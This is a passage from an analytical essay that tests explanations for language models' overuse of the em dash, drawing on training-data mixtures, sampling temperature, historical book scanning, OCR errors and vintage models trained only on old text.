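To test the formula properly, researchers need to train models from scratch on different mixtures and measure the style of the models' output. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this for the format of answers to maths problems. Their corpora included TinyGSM, 12.3 million problems with code solutions written by GPT-3.5, and OpenMathInstruct1, 1.8 million with code solutions written by Mixtral. Each dataset has its own tags and layout, so the researchers could tell which dataset's format a model's answer followed.

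One small model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on one pass over TinyGSM and four over OpenMathInstruct1. Counting repeats, OpenMathInstruct1 supplied 7.2 million of the 19.5 million examples from the two datasets, or 37 per cent. Yet before any post-training, 62 per cent of the model's answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent used the TinyGSM format. The context-dependent formula can explain this if the test questions looked more like those in OpenMathInstruct1. It is harder to reconcile with the result from another model, for which Zhao and colleagues doubled the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 to eight. The formula predicts that OpenMathInstruct1's share of answers should rise from 62 to about 77 per cent, but the shares stayed much the same.

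The extra copies had no visible effect on style until Zhao and colleagues trained both models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. The model with four passes then switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format, while the one with eight passes switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Model size also affected the format. With all three of the study's maths datasets in the mix, the 150-million-parameter model settled on code, while a one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary prose, which had been its rarest format at the start. Neither version of the formula includes model size.

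Source labels make it possible to change the probability of a source directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest. They then compared 4,096 short texts generated with no prompt with texts that began from the label "en.wikipedia.org". The plain average describes only the unprompted case. The label lowered the average toxicity score given by a separate classifier. It also affected an ordinary model, but less than the model trained with labels. This is good evidence that a cue about provenance alone can change what a model writes. However, toxicity depends on content as well as wording, and the experiment didn't count words or punctuation.

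Training with labels may also make a model worse at inferring a text's source when no label is given. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which the researchers knew the hidden source of every text. After a short prompt, models trained with labels identified the source less accurately than models trained without them. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels could identify it accurately. A model therefore has to learn P(i | c), and it is most likely to use the wrong register when the prompt is short.

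Much of the other research on mixtures measured only capability. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on single registers, such as instructions, news, opinion or song lyrics, and on combinations of them. A study of tics needs this design, but they tested the models on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and didn't examine their prose. Models trained on opinion scored surprisingly well, and those trained on news surprisingly poorly. A developer who acted on these results would give more weight to opinionated writing, without knowing how that would affect style.

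Methods for choosing a mixture have the same gap. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes several that use small experiments to predict which proportions will perform well. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that this line of research sorts text by topic, quality and format, but not by narrative structure. Developers who use such methods change the register of the corpus without knowing how this affects which phrases their models use most.

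### How temperature sharpens a mild preference

The sharpening that software applies at a low temperature follows a simple formula. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a dash has a probability of 0.4 at some point in a sentence, and a comma and a colon have 0.3 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares, so the dash rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.47. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable option, so the dash appears every time.

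The size of the effect depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. With six alternatives at 0.1 each, the same dash would rise from 0.4 to 0.73. But if the dash has a probability of 0.3, the comma 0.5 and the colon 0.2, the dash falls to 0.24. The second most likely mark can still gain a little if the other alternatives are unlikely, but its probability approaches 0 as the temperature does. Temperature also affects the choice of register. If the opening words of an essay are slightly more likely than those of a forum post, the model selects them more often at a low temperature, and the essay's rates then apply to the rest of the answer.

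Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a tic that persists at that setting needs an explanation other than temperature. Researchers can check for this with any model that lets them set the temperature.

Training can also change how concentrated the probabilities are. Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch, three of them with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. The model without the bonus used the 24 features at 0.63 times the corpus rate on average. With bonuses of increasing strength, the averages were 0.96, 2.16 and 0.78 times the corpus rate. But the two strongest bonuses made the models much worse at predicting text, so those two results are weak evidence about useful models.

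### Explanations that need no special source

According to some explanations, language models would overuse the em dash even if they were trained on an ordinary corpus, because the mark suits the way the models work.

According to *A fine line* (Lumley, 2025), Maria Sukhareva attributes language models' frequent use of dashes both to the addition of older books, which contain more dashes, to the training data and to the fact that a dash takes fewer tokens than other ways of setting off a parenthetical remark. Goedecke accepts the explanation about books but not the one about tokens, arguing that a comma would be just as short in many sentences, including those with the "it's not X" construction. Goedecke adds that if GPT-4o were under pressure to save tokens, it could save far more by rambling less.

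Goedecke also criticises an experiment in which models paraphrased sentences containing dashes and produced longer versions. Paraphrasing might lengthen any sentence, so the experiment needs a comparison with paraphrases of sentences that had no dashes.

A more basic difficulty is that pretraining doesn't reward short text. The model learns to predict documents whose length is already fixed, so it gains nothing from a shorter wording. Pressure to be brief could come from post-training, if raters or reward models prefer short answers. But Claude Fable 5.2 writes shorter replies than its predecessor and has almost stopped using dashes. A preference can also exist where it saves no tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei found that tokenisers generally split British forms into more pieces than American ones, but even in sentence pairs with equal token counts, all ten models they tested assigned the American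 version a higher probability.

The other structural explanation is that almost anything can follow a dash, whereas a colon commits the writer to an explanation and a semicolon to a parallel thought. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba compares a language model to someone at a typewriter with no backspace key, who has to choose a punctuation mark before working out the next clause. Lamba argues that the model uses the dash again and again because it is "rarely wrong", even where an editor would prefer a comma. Goedecke had already rejected a more general version of this idea, arguing that other marks are just as flexible and that "playing it safe" may not be a good description of how models generate text.

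The argument is incomplete because a well-trained model already allows for its uncertainty about the next clause. For example, an explanation, a parallel thought and an aside might be equally likely to follow at some point in a sentence. Human writers might use a dash before each of them 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise use a colon for the explanation, a semicolon for the parallel thought and a comma for the aside. The model generates the mark before the clause, so it should give the dash a probability of 40 per cent and the other three marks 20 per cent each. If software samples from these probabilities unaltered, the model uses dashes at the same rate as people do.

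Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities and raises the dash's share to 57 per cent. At 0 the dash appears every time, although it was not the most likely mark for any of the three continuations. Flexibility alone therefore gives the human rate, but it could cause overuse when combined with a low temperature or with post-training that sharpens the probabilities in a similar way.

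Both structural explanations also have to account for the differences between models. According to Goedecke, GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes and GPT-4o used about ten times as many, though both write one token at a time. Rates also varied widely among Freeburg's twelve models, from zero upwards. All the models might still share a structural advantage that post-training strengthens in some and cancels in others, but post-training would then explain why only some have the tic.

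Lamba offers a prediction that could show whether such an advantage exists. The surplus of dashes over human use should be largest where the text could continue in many ways, and small where the next clause is easy to predict. In Hindi, which doesn't conventionally use the em dash, models should overuse some other flexible connector instead. Lamba presents the theory as untested. The example above suggests running the test at several temperatures, because if flexibility works only through sharpened sampling, the surplus should disappear at a temperature of 1.

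## Old books and the em dash

Public evidence can help test Goedecke's guess that models picked up the em dash from old print books. Court records show when Anthropic began buying print books to scan, and linguists have estimated how often English books used dashes in different periods.

### Goedecke's argument

Goedecke notes that by July 2024, GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5 did in November 2022. GPT-4.1 used even more, and models from Anthropic, Google and Chinese companies use them too. Goedecke therefore looks for something that changed across the industry in those 20 months, and settles on the training data.

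On this account, OpenAI trained on public web pages and pirated e-books in 2022, and AI companies later began to scan print books because they needed more high-quality text. Goedecke uses court filings to date the start of Anthropic's scanning to February 2024, and assumes that OpenAI did something similar. Pirated collections probably favour the recent, popular books that people want to download, so companies that wanted more would have had to buy older ones. Dash use in English peaked around 1860. Models that learned from books of that period would use more dashes than people do now, and users would find it hard to prevent this by prompting.

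On 99% Invisible, Goedecke called this explanation "pure speculation." It is right only if OpenAI scanned books before it trained GPT-4o, many of those books were old, and old books contain enough extra dashes to account for the increase.

### Which books companies trained on

The most detailed public record comes from a copyright lawsuit three authors brought against Anthropic. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. The company therefore had over seven million pirated copies before ChatGPT came out.

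In February 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring he asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars buying millions of print books, many of them second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. A court ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

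These dates fit poorly with Goedecke's argument. Anthropic hired Turvey in February 2024 and started scanning later, probably not before the spring. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so its pretraining must have finished some time before that. If scanned books gave GPT-4o its dashes, OpenAI must have started scanning well before Anthropic did. That is possible, but there is no public record of whether or when OpenAI scanned books. Goedecke acknowledges this gap and adds that if OpenAI had started before GPT-3.5, scanning couldn't explain the change. The timing fits better for GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

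It's also unclear how old the scanned books were, because the court order doesn't break them down by date. It does list nine books by the three plaintiffs among Anthropic's scans, all published since 2013. Living authors were bound to bring the case, so these nine can't be used to estimate the proportion of recent books, but they show that Anthropic didn't scan only old ones. The court also found that Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of".

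Anthropic had little reason to seek out old books. By 2024, US copyright had expired on books published before 1929, and Project Gutenberg had offered the best-known classics as free downloads for decades. Buying and cutting up a print copy makes the most sense for a book that is still in copyright. Goedecke raises a similar concern, that pirated collections may already have contained many older public-domain books.

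Anthropic also did not necessarily train on every book it owned. Its engineers selected subsets of the library for each model, and the two subsets of scanned books that the court describes were each a fraction of the total. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of the make-up of its training mixes, then took it back in April 2025. The argument depends on the sampling weight of scanned books, which is therefore unknown even for the company with the best public record.

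Some modern models are trained on old books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens, which Google began scanning in 2006. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work. The developers of K2-V2, an open reasoning model, used the dataset as a source of long documents in midtraining, according to *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti et al., 2026). But the public release came in June 2025, too late to be used in training GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

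The collection also gives an idea of what a large research library would add to a corpus. The full Harvard collection has 1,075,899 volumes, some of which were not released. Cargnelutti and colleagues found usable publication dates for 729,604 of them.

| Publication date | Volumes | Share of dated volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1820 | 31,680 | 4% |
| 1820–1849 | 89,140 | 12% |
| 1850–1869 | 102,182 | 14% |
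| 1870–1889 | 154,215 | 21% |
| 1890–1909 | 238,705 | 33% |
| 1910–1929 | 89,338 | 12% |
| 1930 or later | 24,344 | 3% |

Only 14 per cent of the dated volumes come from the two decades around the 1860 peak, and the median date is in the late 1880s, so even a company that trained on this whole library would mostly add text from after the peak. The table covers all languages, and less than half of the collection is in English.

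### Dashes in English since the eighteenth century

Goedecke quotes a study of punctuation that found that dash use increased after 1750, peaked at about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words in 1860, fell until the 1950s and has since fluctuated between 2.5 and 2.75.

The timing fits what literary historians say about the novel. In the 99% Invisible episode, Keith Houston, who wrote a history of punctuation, explains that early novelists used the dash to capture the rhythm of speech. An excerpt from Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, which began to appear in 1759, has seven dashes in 73 words. Novelists also used dashes to blank out names, as Jane Austen did with a regiment's name in *Pride and Prejudice*, which made an invented story seem like a true account with real identities concealed.

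Editors often removed authors' dashes. Emily Dickinson's first editors kept only 52 of the 1,151 dashes in the poems they published in 1890, and one writer who studied Austen's dashes estimates that editors removed more than 6,000 from *Pride and Prejudice*. The number of dashes in a model's training data therefore depends on the editions it includes as well as the authors.

Goedecke links to the punctuation study without naming it, but it is probably Sun and Wang's *Frequency distributions of punctuation marks in English* (2018). The subject matches, and 99% Invisible also attributes the nineteenth-century rise to a 2018 academic study. Sun and Wang cite both the Google Books Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words and marks appear in Google's scanned books, and a software package for downloading its data. The other historical collection they cite, the Corpus of Historical American English,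 starts in the early nineteenth century and couldn't show a rise after 1750, so the curve almost certainly comes from Google Books.

If so, the modern figure of about 2.6 dashes per 1,000 words describes printed books, not English in general, which would help explain why it is several times the rate Pew found on the web. Goedecke would then be comparing old books with new ones.

The decline since 1860 may also partly reflect which books libraries acquired, because punctuation varies with the kind of writing. Editing Research's *punctuation changes based on genre* (2023) summarises another part of Sun and Wang's work, which compared ten marks across speech, fiction, magazines, newspapers and academic prose. Academic writing had the most semicolons and parentheses, fiction the most full stops, and newspapers the most hyphens. The dash was not among the ten marks, but its use probably varies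 by genre too. If the share of technical and academic books in Google's collection grew after 1860, average dash use could have fallen even if novelists used dashes as often as before.

### How many dashes old books could add

As a simple test, the table uses the weighted average from the previous section to compare the dash rates of various mixtures with those in Freeburg's essay test. It assumes 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words for text from 1860 and 2.6 for modern text, which is roughly the middle of the present-day range.

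| Text | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Modern text only | 2.6 |
| One fifth from 1860 | 2.8 |
| Half from 1860 | 3.1 |
| All from 1860 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o's essays | 4.12 |
| GPT-4.1's essays | 10.62 |

If a fifth of the training text came from the peak of em dash use, the average rate would rise by about 7 per cent, which no reader would notice. Even a corpus made up entirely of such text has a lower rate than GPT-4o and only a third of GPT-4.1's. A prompt can make a model draw more heavily on its old books, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a model that drew on nothing else would still average only 3.5.

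These assumptions are also generous. If dash use fell steadily between 1860 and the 1950s, a book from the late 1880s, the middle of the Harvard collection, would have about 3.2 dashes per 1,000 words. Goedecke says books from the late 1800s and early 1900s have roughly 30 per cent more dashes than contemporary prose, but that figure is for the peak in dash use.

Old books look more important if the rest of the corpus comes from the web. Pew's em dash rate for English web pages in early 2023 was 0.58. If text from 1860 made up a fifth of a corpus of such pages, the average would double to 1.16. The same share of modern book text would raise it to 0.98, so about 70 per cent of the increase comes from adding books of any age. A better hypothesis would be that companies added a lot of professionally edited prose from any period. That would fit what is known about Anthropic's purchases, though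 the resulting rate is still only about a quarter of GPT-4o's.

The tenfold increase between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is even harder to explain with books. Replacing pure web text with text written entirely in 1860 would multiply the dash rate by only six. GPT-3.5 was also probably trained on plenty of books already, since Goedecke assumes that OpenAI was using pirated ones by 2022. If it wrote a tenth as many dashes as GPT-4o, its rate was around 0.4 per 1,000 words, far below that of any modern book collection and slightly below the web's. Something was probably holding GPT-3.5's rate down, so part of the increase may need an explanation other than a new supply of old books.

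### Could models be imitating particular books?

The best reply to this arithmetic is that a model need not imitate the average book. Some famous novels have far more dashes than the average for their time. Goedecke notes that *Moby-Dick* has 1,728. Figures from 99% Invisible work out to 4.5 dashes per 1,000 words for *Oliver Twist*, 7.8 for *Moby-Dick* and 11.1 for *Jane Eyre*. The rate for *Oliver Twist* is close to GPT-4o's, and the rate for *Jane Eyre* is slightly above GPT-4.1's.

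Classics also make up more of a corpus than their length suggests, because they exist in many editions and people quote them all over the web. The pirated libraries that Anthropic downloaded contained five copies of *The Herd*, a recent novel by one of the plaintiffs, and probably many more of *Jane Eyre*. Anthropic could delete duplicates before training, but different editions and long quotations are harder to detect. Research on memorisation suggests that heavy repetition can have a disproportionate effect on a model, at least for exact wording.

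Old books could explain GPT-4o's rate of em dashes, but the model would have to draw on them heavily. If the rest of the text had the modern rate of 2.6, prose like *Jane Eyre* would need a weight of 18 per cent to produce GPT-4o's rate and 94 per cent to produce GPT-4.1's. These weights apply as the model writes, after the prompt has had its effect, so the training corpus wouldn't have to consist mostly of such prose. But GPT-4.1 would have to draw almost entirely on its most dash-filled novels when someone asks for an essay on an everyday topic.

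Old novels seem unlikely to be the source of em dashes in a model's ordinary prose, because a prompt for such prose should lead the model towards modern essays and articles. If the dashes came from novels, they should be most common when a model writes fiction, especially fiction set in the nineteenth century, and much rarer in a product description or an explanation of a tax form. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same number of prompts in each genre and measuring how much more often it uses dashes than people do in that genre. Readers complain mostly about dashes in emails, job applications and other ordinary prose.

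Pretraining gives a model no reason to treat dashes as a sign of good writing in general and use them everywhere, because expecting a novelist's punctuation in an email would make its next-token predictions worse. Post-training might give it a reason, if raters preferred answers that sounded literary. The model would then have learned how to use dashes from novels and how often to use them from the raters' preferences.

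### Models don't otherwise sound Victorian

Goedecke is puzzled that AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick* if its punctuation comes from books of that period. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Next-token prediction trains a model on every part of a text, so a model strongly influenced by old books should also pick up their vocabulary, sentence structure and other punctuation.

Semicolons are a good test of the old-books explanation because old prose is full of them. Yet in Mahapatra's counts, models used both semicolons and em dashes less often than the corpus did, and the shortfall was larger for semicolons. Some newer models may differ. Goedecke thinks GPT-5 overuses semicolons, but attributes this to pressure to be brief rather than to old books.

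Older writers also used the dash differently from models. All seven dashes in the Sterne excerpt directly follow a colon, a semicolon or a comma, and this double punctuation remained common well into the nineteenth century. Models nearly always use a dash by itself. Old books also contain dashes that mark broken-off speech and blanked-out names, which rarely come up in an essay or an email. The rate of 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words in 1860 therefore includes some uses that seldom arise in models' writing, and it overstates how many dashes a modern answer could imitate.

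Post-training might have removed the archaic words and double punctuation but left the dash, because raters disliked the first two and didn't mind the dash. This is consistent with Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI added dashes because users liked them. But it abandons most of the claim that old books are responsible, because a model trained on ordinary modern books would also know how to use dashes, and the same raters could have favoured them.

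### Differences between companies

Companies that trained on similar books have models that differ widely in their use of em dashes, which is evidence against old books being the main cause. Freeburg found no em dashes in about 40,000 words from two of Meta's Llama models, and confirmed that the models weren't writing double hyphens or en dashes instead. Meta may have used fewer old books, but the base version of the smaller model did write a few em dashes, so post-training had evidently removed whatever habit the corpus had left. Old books may still have influenced GPT-4o, but the Llama results show that a company can override such an influence completely.

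Google's models would be the obvious candidates for having trained on many old books, since Google scanned the Harvard volumes and those of other libraries. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro used dashes at about the mean rate of Freeburg's human essays, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than half as many. Google hasn't said how much it trained Gemini on its library scans, so this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

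Goedecke also suggests that old books explain why it is so hard to make models stop using dashes. Freeburg tested this by telling four models not to use them. GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 to 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 from 8.66 to 1.57. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 8.46 to zero, even though its maker, Anthropic, is the company whose mass scanning of print books is on record. How well a model obeys such an instruction probably depends more on how the company trained it to follow instructions than on the text in its training data. OpenAI seems to have solved the problem later without announcing a change in training data, since Altman said in November 2025 that ChatGPT now obeyed users who asked it not to use dashes.

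Freeburg considers the old-books and Markdown explanations compatible, because both kinds of text could have contributed to a tendency to use em dashes that post-training then strengthened. This is reasonable, but it makes the old-books explanation very hard to refute, because a model that uses many dashes counts as evidence of the tendency and a model that uses none counts as evidence that post-training removed it. A fairer test would compare two base models that differ only in whether their training data included old books. None of the companies whose models use the most dashes has published such a comparison.

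### How digital editions record the dash

A printed dash can enter a corpus in several forms. The em dash is a single character, but Lumley points out that some people type two hyphens instead. Many of Project Gutenberg's older plain-text files also use two hyphens. In scanned books, the form depends on the OCR software. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found that OCR had treated hyphens and dashes inconsistently across the Harvard collection. They left the visible dashes unchanged in the published text, and standardised punctuation only in temporary copies used for tasks such as finding duplicates.

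Such differences can distort a count, as they did in the CHI conference papers. Kosch and colleagues found that when the encoding changed in 2001, double hyphens fell from 0.47 to 0.06 per 1,000 tokens and en dashes rose from 0.005 to 0.83, but the total number of dashes stayed almost the same. The Google Books curve could contain similar errors, because it also depends on how software read the printed marks.

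How a book prints its dashes also affects what a model learns. Two hyphens and an em dash are different tokens or sequences of tokens, so a model mostly learns to write double hyphens from a novel that uses them. If a corpus contained one edition of *Moby-Dick* with em dashes and another with double hyphens, a search for the em dash alone would find 3.9 per 1,000 words instead of 7.8. The lower figure would be the right one for how often a model should write the em dash itself, and the higher figure for how often it should interrupt a sentence with a dash of any kind.

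Some people have proposed that encoding fully explains the em dashes. Goedecke mentions a report that the chief executive of Medium, a blogging site, thinks his company is responsible, because Medium automatically turns two hyphens into an em dash and its articles were good training data. Goedecke rejects this and similar theories, including the theory that hyphens were misread as em dashes, because they explain why a model would choose one character over another but not why it would interrupt its sentences more often than people do. A model that had seen "double-crossed" with its hyphen misread as an em dash would learn to put em dashes inside compound words.

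This is a good argument against encoding as an explanation of overuse, but encoding could still account for part of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. If OpenAI's earlier books came largely from plain-text files with double hyphens, and its later ones from scans or e-books with real em dashes, the em dash would have become more common in the corpus even if the books were equally old and contained equally many dashes. Goedecke gives no method for the tenfold figure, so it isn't clear whether it includes other forms of the dash. Anyone with saved GPT-3.5 answers could count the double hyphens and spaced hyphens in them. If these are common, the change between the models was more in typography than in style.

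## What scanned text leaves in a model: reading errors and models trained only on old books

Software that reads scanned pages makes mistakes, and a language model trained on the text can learn them. Human writers would very rarely make most of these mistakes, so the mistakes can identify a source, which a dash or a common word can't. Researchers have also trained several models almost entirely on old scanned text, which is the closest anyone has come to changing only a model's corpus and seeing how its style changes.

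### How scanning goes wrong

The simplest mistake is a misread character. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, give an example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, where OCR software turned "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen". The software also often breaks a word in two by inserting a space where the printer split it at the end of a line. Scans also include marks the author didn't make. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had to remove library stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers and notes about donors from their training books.

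Mistakes in the order of the text do more damage. Software that misses the gap between two columns reads straight across and joins half of one sentence to half of another. It can also separate a column from the rest of its table. In a patent report from 1906, Lowry-Duda and colleagues found a paragraph containing only "General Electric Company", repeated many times, because the software had read down a column of company names.

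In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured both kinds of damage in 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and other periodicals. Automatic checks flagged 1.83 per cent of the words in scanned documents, compared with 0.26 per cent in texts that people had transcribed, so roughly 1.6 per cent of the scanned words were real errors. Kocur then tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68 per cent of the characters were wrong. Kocur couldn't restore the other nine, because lines from two columns alternated, pieces of neighbouring articles were mixed in or clauses broke off mid-word.

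Twenty passages is a small sample, and Kocur worked without the page images. But the result suggests that the share of wrong characters, the usual measure of OCR quality, misses the worst damage. A filter that checks one line at a time also misses it, because a readable line can be in the wrong place.

### Why a rare error is better evidence than a common mark

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's corpus included a certain source, S, and sees the model produce a certain feature, E. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this evidence on the odds:

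odds of S after seeing E = odds of S before × P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

An em dash in a model's output hardly changes the odds that the model was trained on a particular collection of old books, because nearly any model trained on English can write one. A nonsensical phrase that exists only because software merged two columns is much stronger evidence, because models that weren't trained on the page almost never produce it. Suppose a model trained on the page completes a suitable sentence with the phrase one time in five, and other models do so one time in 100,000. The phrase is then 20,000 times as likely to come from a model trained on the page, which raises initial odds of 1 to 100 that the page was in the training data to 200 to 1.

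How often a model uses a common punctuation mark is more informative than whether it uses it at all. But scanning distorts these rates too, as Kosch and colleagues found when they counted em dashes in the CHI papers.

Rare scanning errors are limited evidence of what a model was trained on. A stray symbol inside a word shows only that the corpus contained some scanned text, because many scans contain such symbols. A more distinctive error may have spread to other documents before the model was trained. It would then show where the phrase began, but not which document the model learned it from. The absence of an error proves little, since models seldom reproduce a string that appeared only once in training. Even an exact match with a source shows only that the source was in the corpus, not that it affected how often the model uses dashes.

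### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a scientific term that means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated mistakes.

In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers set in columns. When they were later digitised, the software joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another. In 2017 and 2019, the term "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two papers from Iran. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so the intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique.

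The term became more frequent in the 2020s. By April 2025, it had appeared in 22 papers, according to Google Scholar. One of them was the subject of a contested retraction at Springer Nature. Another publisher, Elsevier, first tried to justify the term and then issued a correction.

To test whether language models had learned the term, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The 17 most likely completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the term and were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. Snoswell and colleagues then compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

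| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A scan joined "vegetative" to "electron" | The digitised pages | Shown |
| Iranian papers used the term because of a translation error | Two Farsi words that differ by one dot | Inferred |
| GPT-3 produces the term and GPT-2 and BERT don't | Completion tests | Shown |
| GPT-3 learned the term from Common Crawl | Comparison of known training sets | Inferred |
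| Language models helped spread the term in the 2020s | Timing, and the completion tests | Inferred |

Common Crawl is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and bigger models memorise more rare strings. BERT was designed to fill in missing words, so a completion test suits it less well. GPT-3's training data also included books and Wikipedia. A stronger test would compare two models of the same size and design, only one of which was trained on Common Crawl.

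Because the term has two separate origins, it is also weaker evidence that a model learned from the scanned pages, directly or indirectly. GPT-3 came out in 2020, after both Iranian papers, and could have learned the term from them. News reports about the error have since added more copies to the web, so newer models could have learned it from those reports instead.

The tests also don't show that models overuse the term in ordinary writing, because the researchers gave them passages likely to elicit it. Still, this is much better evidence of where the term came from than anyone has for the em dash, because a model could have learned the term from very few places.

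### "Digitized by Google"

Library scans contain another kind of text that isn't part of the book, and the software often reads it correctly. *TimeCapsule LLM*, the documentation for a project that trains models on London texts from 1800 to 1875, notes that version 0.5 still wrote "Digitized by Google". That version was tiny, with 123 million parameters and about 435 megabytes of training text. Luo and colleagues attribute the phrase to a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same project, but the documentation lists it under version 0.5.

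Tracing the phrase to the training data takes little inference, because the developer chose the training texts, no author could have written the phrase before 1875, and Google puts the notice on its scans. But the phrase can't be traced to a particular book, because the same notice appears in so many books.

Sampling probably removes many of the reading errors that models would otherwise reproduce from scanned text. A model that matched a corpus like Kocur's exactly would garble about 1.6 per cent of its words. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a garbled word falls to about 0.03 per cent, even if all misreadings of a word are counted as one option. In practice each individual misreading is rarer than this assumes, so the reduction is larger. By contrast, a lower temperature makes a model more likely to complete a fixed notice it has begun. Once it has written "Digitized by", the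 word "Google" is already almost certain to follow.

Sampling at a low temperature therefore hides the random errors that a model learned from scanned text but preserves the repeated ones, so an answer without errors doesn't show that the training data had none.

### What vintage models can and can't control for

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. Comparing one with a modern model is the closest available approximation to an experiment that changes only the training corpus. The later TimeCapsule model in the table comes from *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026).

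| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 97.7% from Harvard Library's books | 1913 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words, mostly British | 1875 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest model) | 349 million | 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly periodicals | 1918 |

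Talkie allows the cleanest comparison because Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin". They used the same architecture and the same amount of computing but trained it on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, so differences between the two models should come from their training text.

Talkie's training text differs from its twin's in more than age. Talkie's corpus is largely published print, much of it professionally edited, while FineWeb ranges from news articles to forum posts. The subjects also differ, and only Talkie's text is full of scanning errors. If Talkie used more dashes than its twin, the cause could be the age of the text or its editing. Telling these causes apart would require a third model, trained on recent books.

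Levine and colleagues measured the effect of scanning errors on learning. They trained models on three versions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results of 63 tests. With the same amount of computing, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from conventional OCR text as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Some of the gap between Talkie and its twin must therefore come from bad scans. The tests measured capability, so they don't show whether scanning errors affect style.

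Newer OCR systems built on language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old texts. They might also change wording or punctuation to match their own style, which could leave a modern model's tics in a scanned Victorian novel, but nobody seems to have checked for this.

Vintage corpora also contain some modern text. Talkie can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations, which came after its cut-off. An early version of TypewriterLM described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues identified the probable source as the journal of the House of Representatives, which the library had catalogued under 1789, the year the series began. Kocur estimates that text known to date from after the cut-off makes up 0.04 to 0.38 per cent of the Polish corpus. Leaks this small can teach a model a fact but would hardly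 change how often it uses a punctuation mark.

Novels make up only a small part of some of these collections. Of TimeCapsule's documents, 37 per cent are parliamentary and legal papers and 7 per cent are literary fiction. Training a vintage model therefore tests the influence of old print in general, whereas the best argument that the em dash comes from old books relies on a few novels with unusually many dashes.

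### Does the corpus change the style?

The Talkie twins show that it does, at least in the probabilities they assign. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. For each question, it compares the probability a model gives the authentic answer with those it gives wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often each base model gave the authentic answer a higher probability.

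| Type of question | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Choosing a passage that fits a period and author | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

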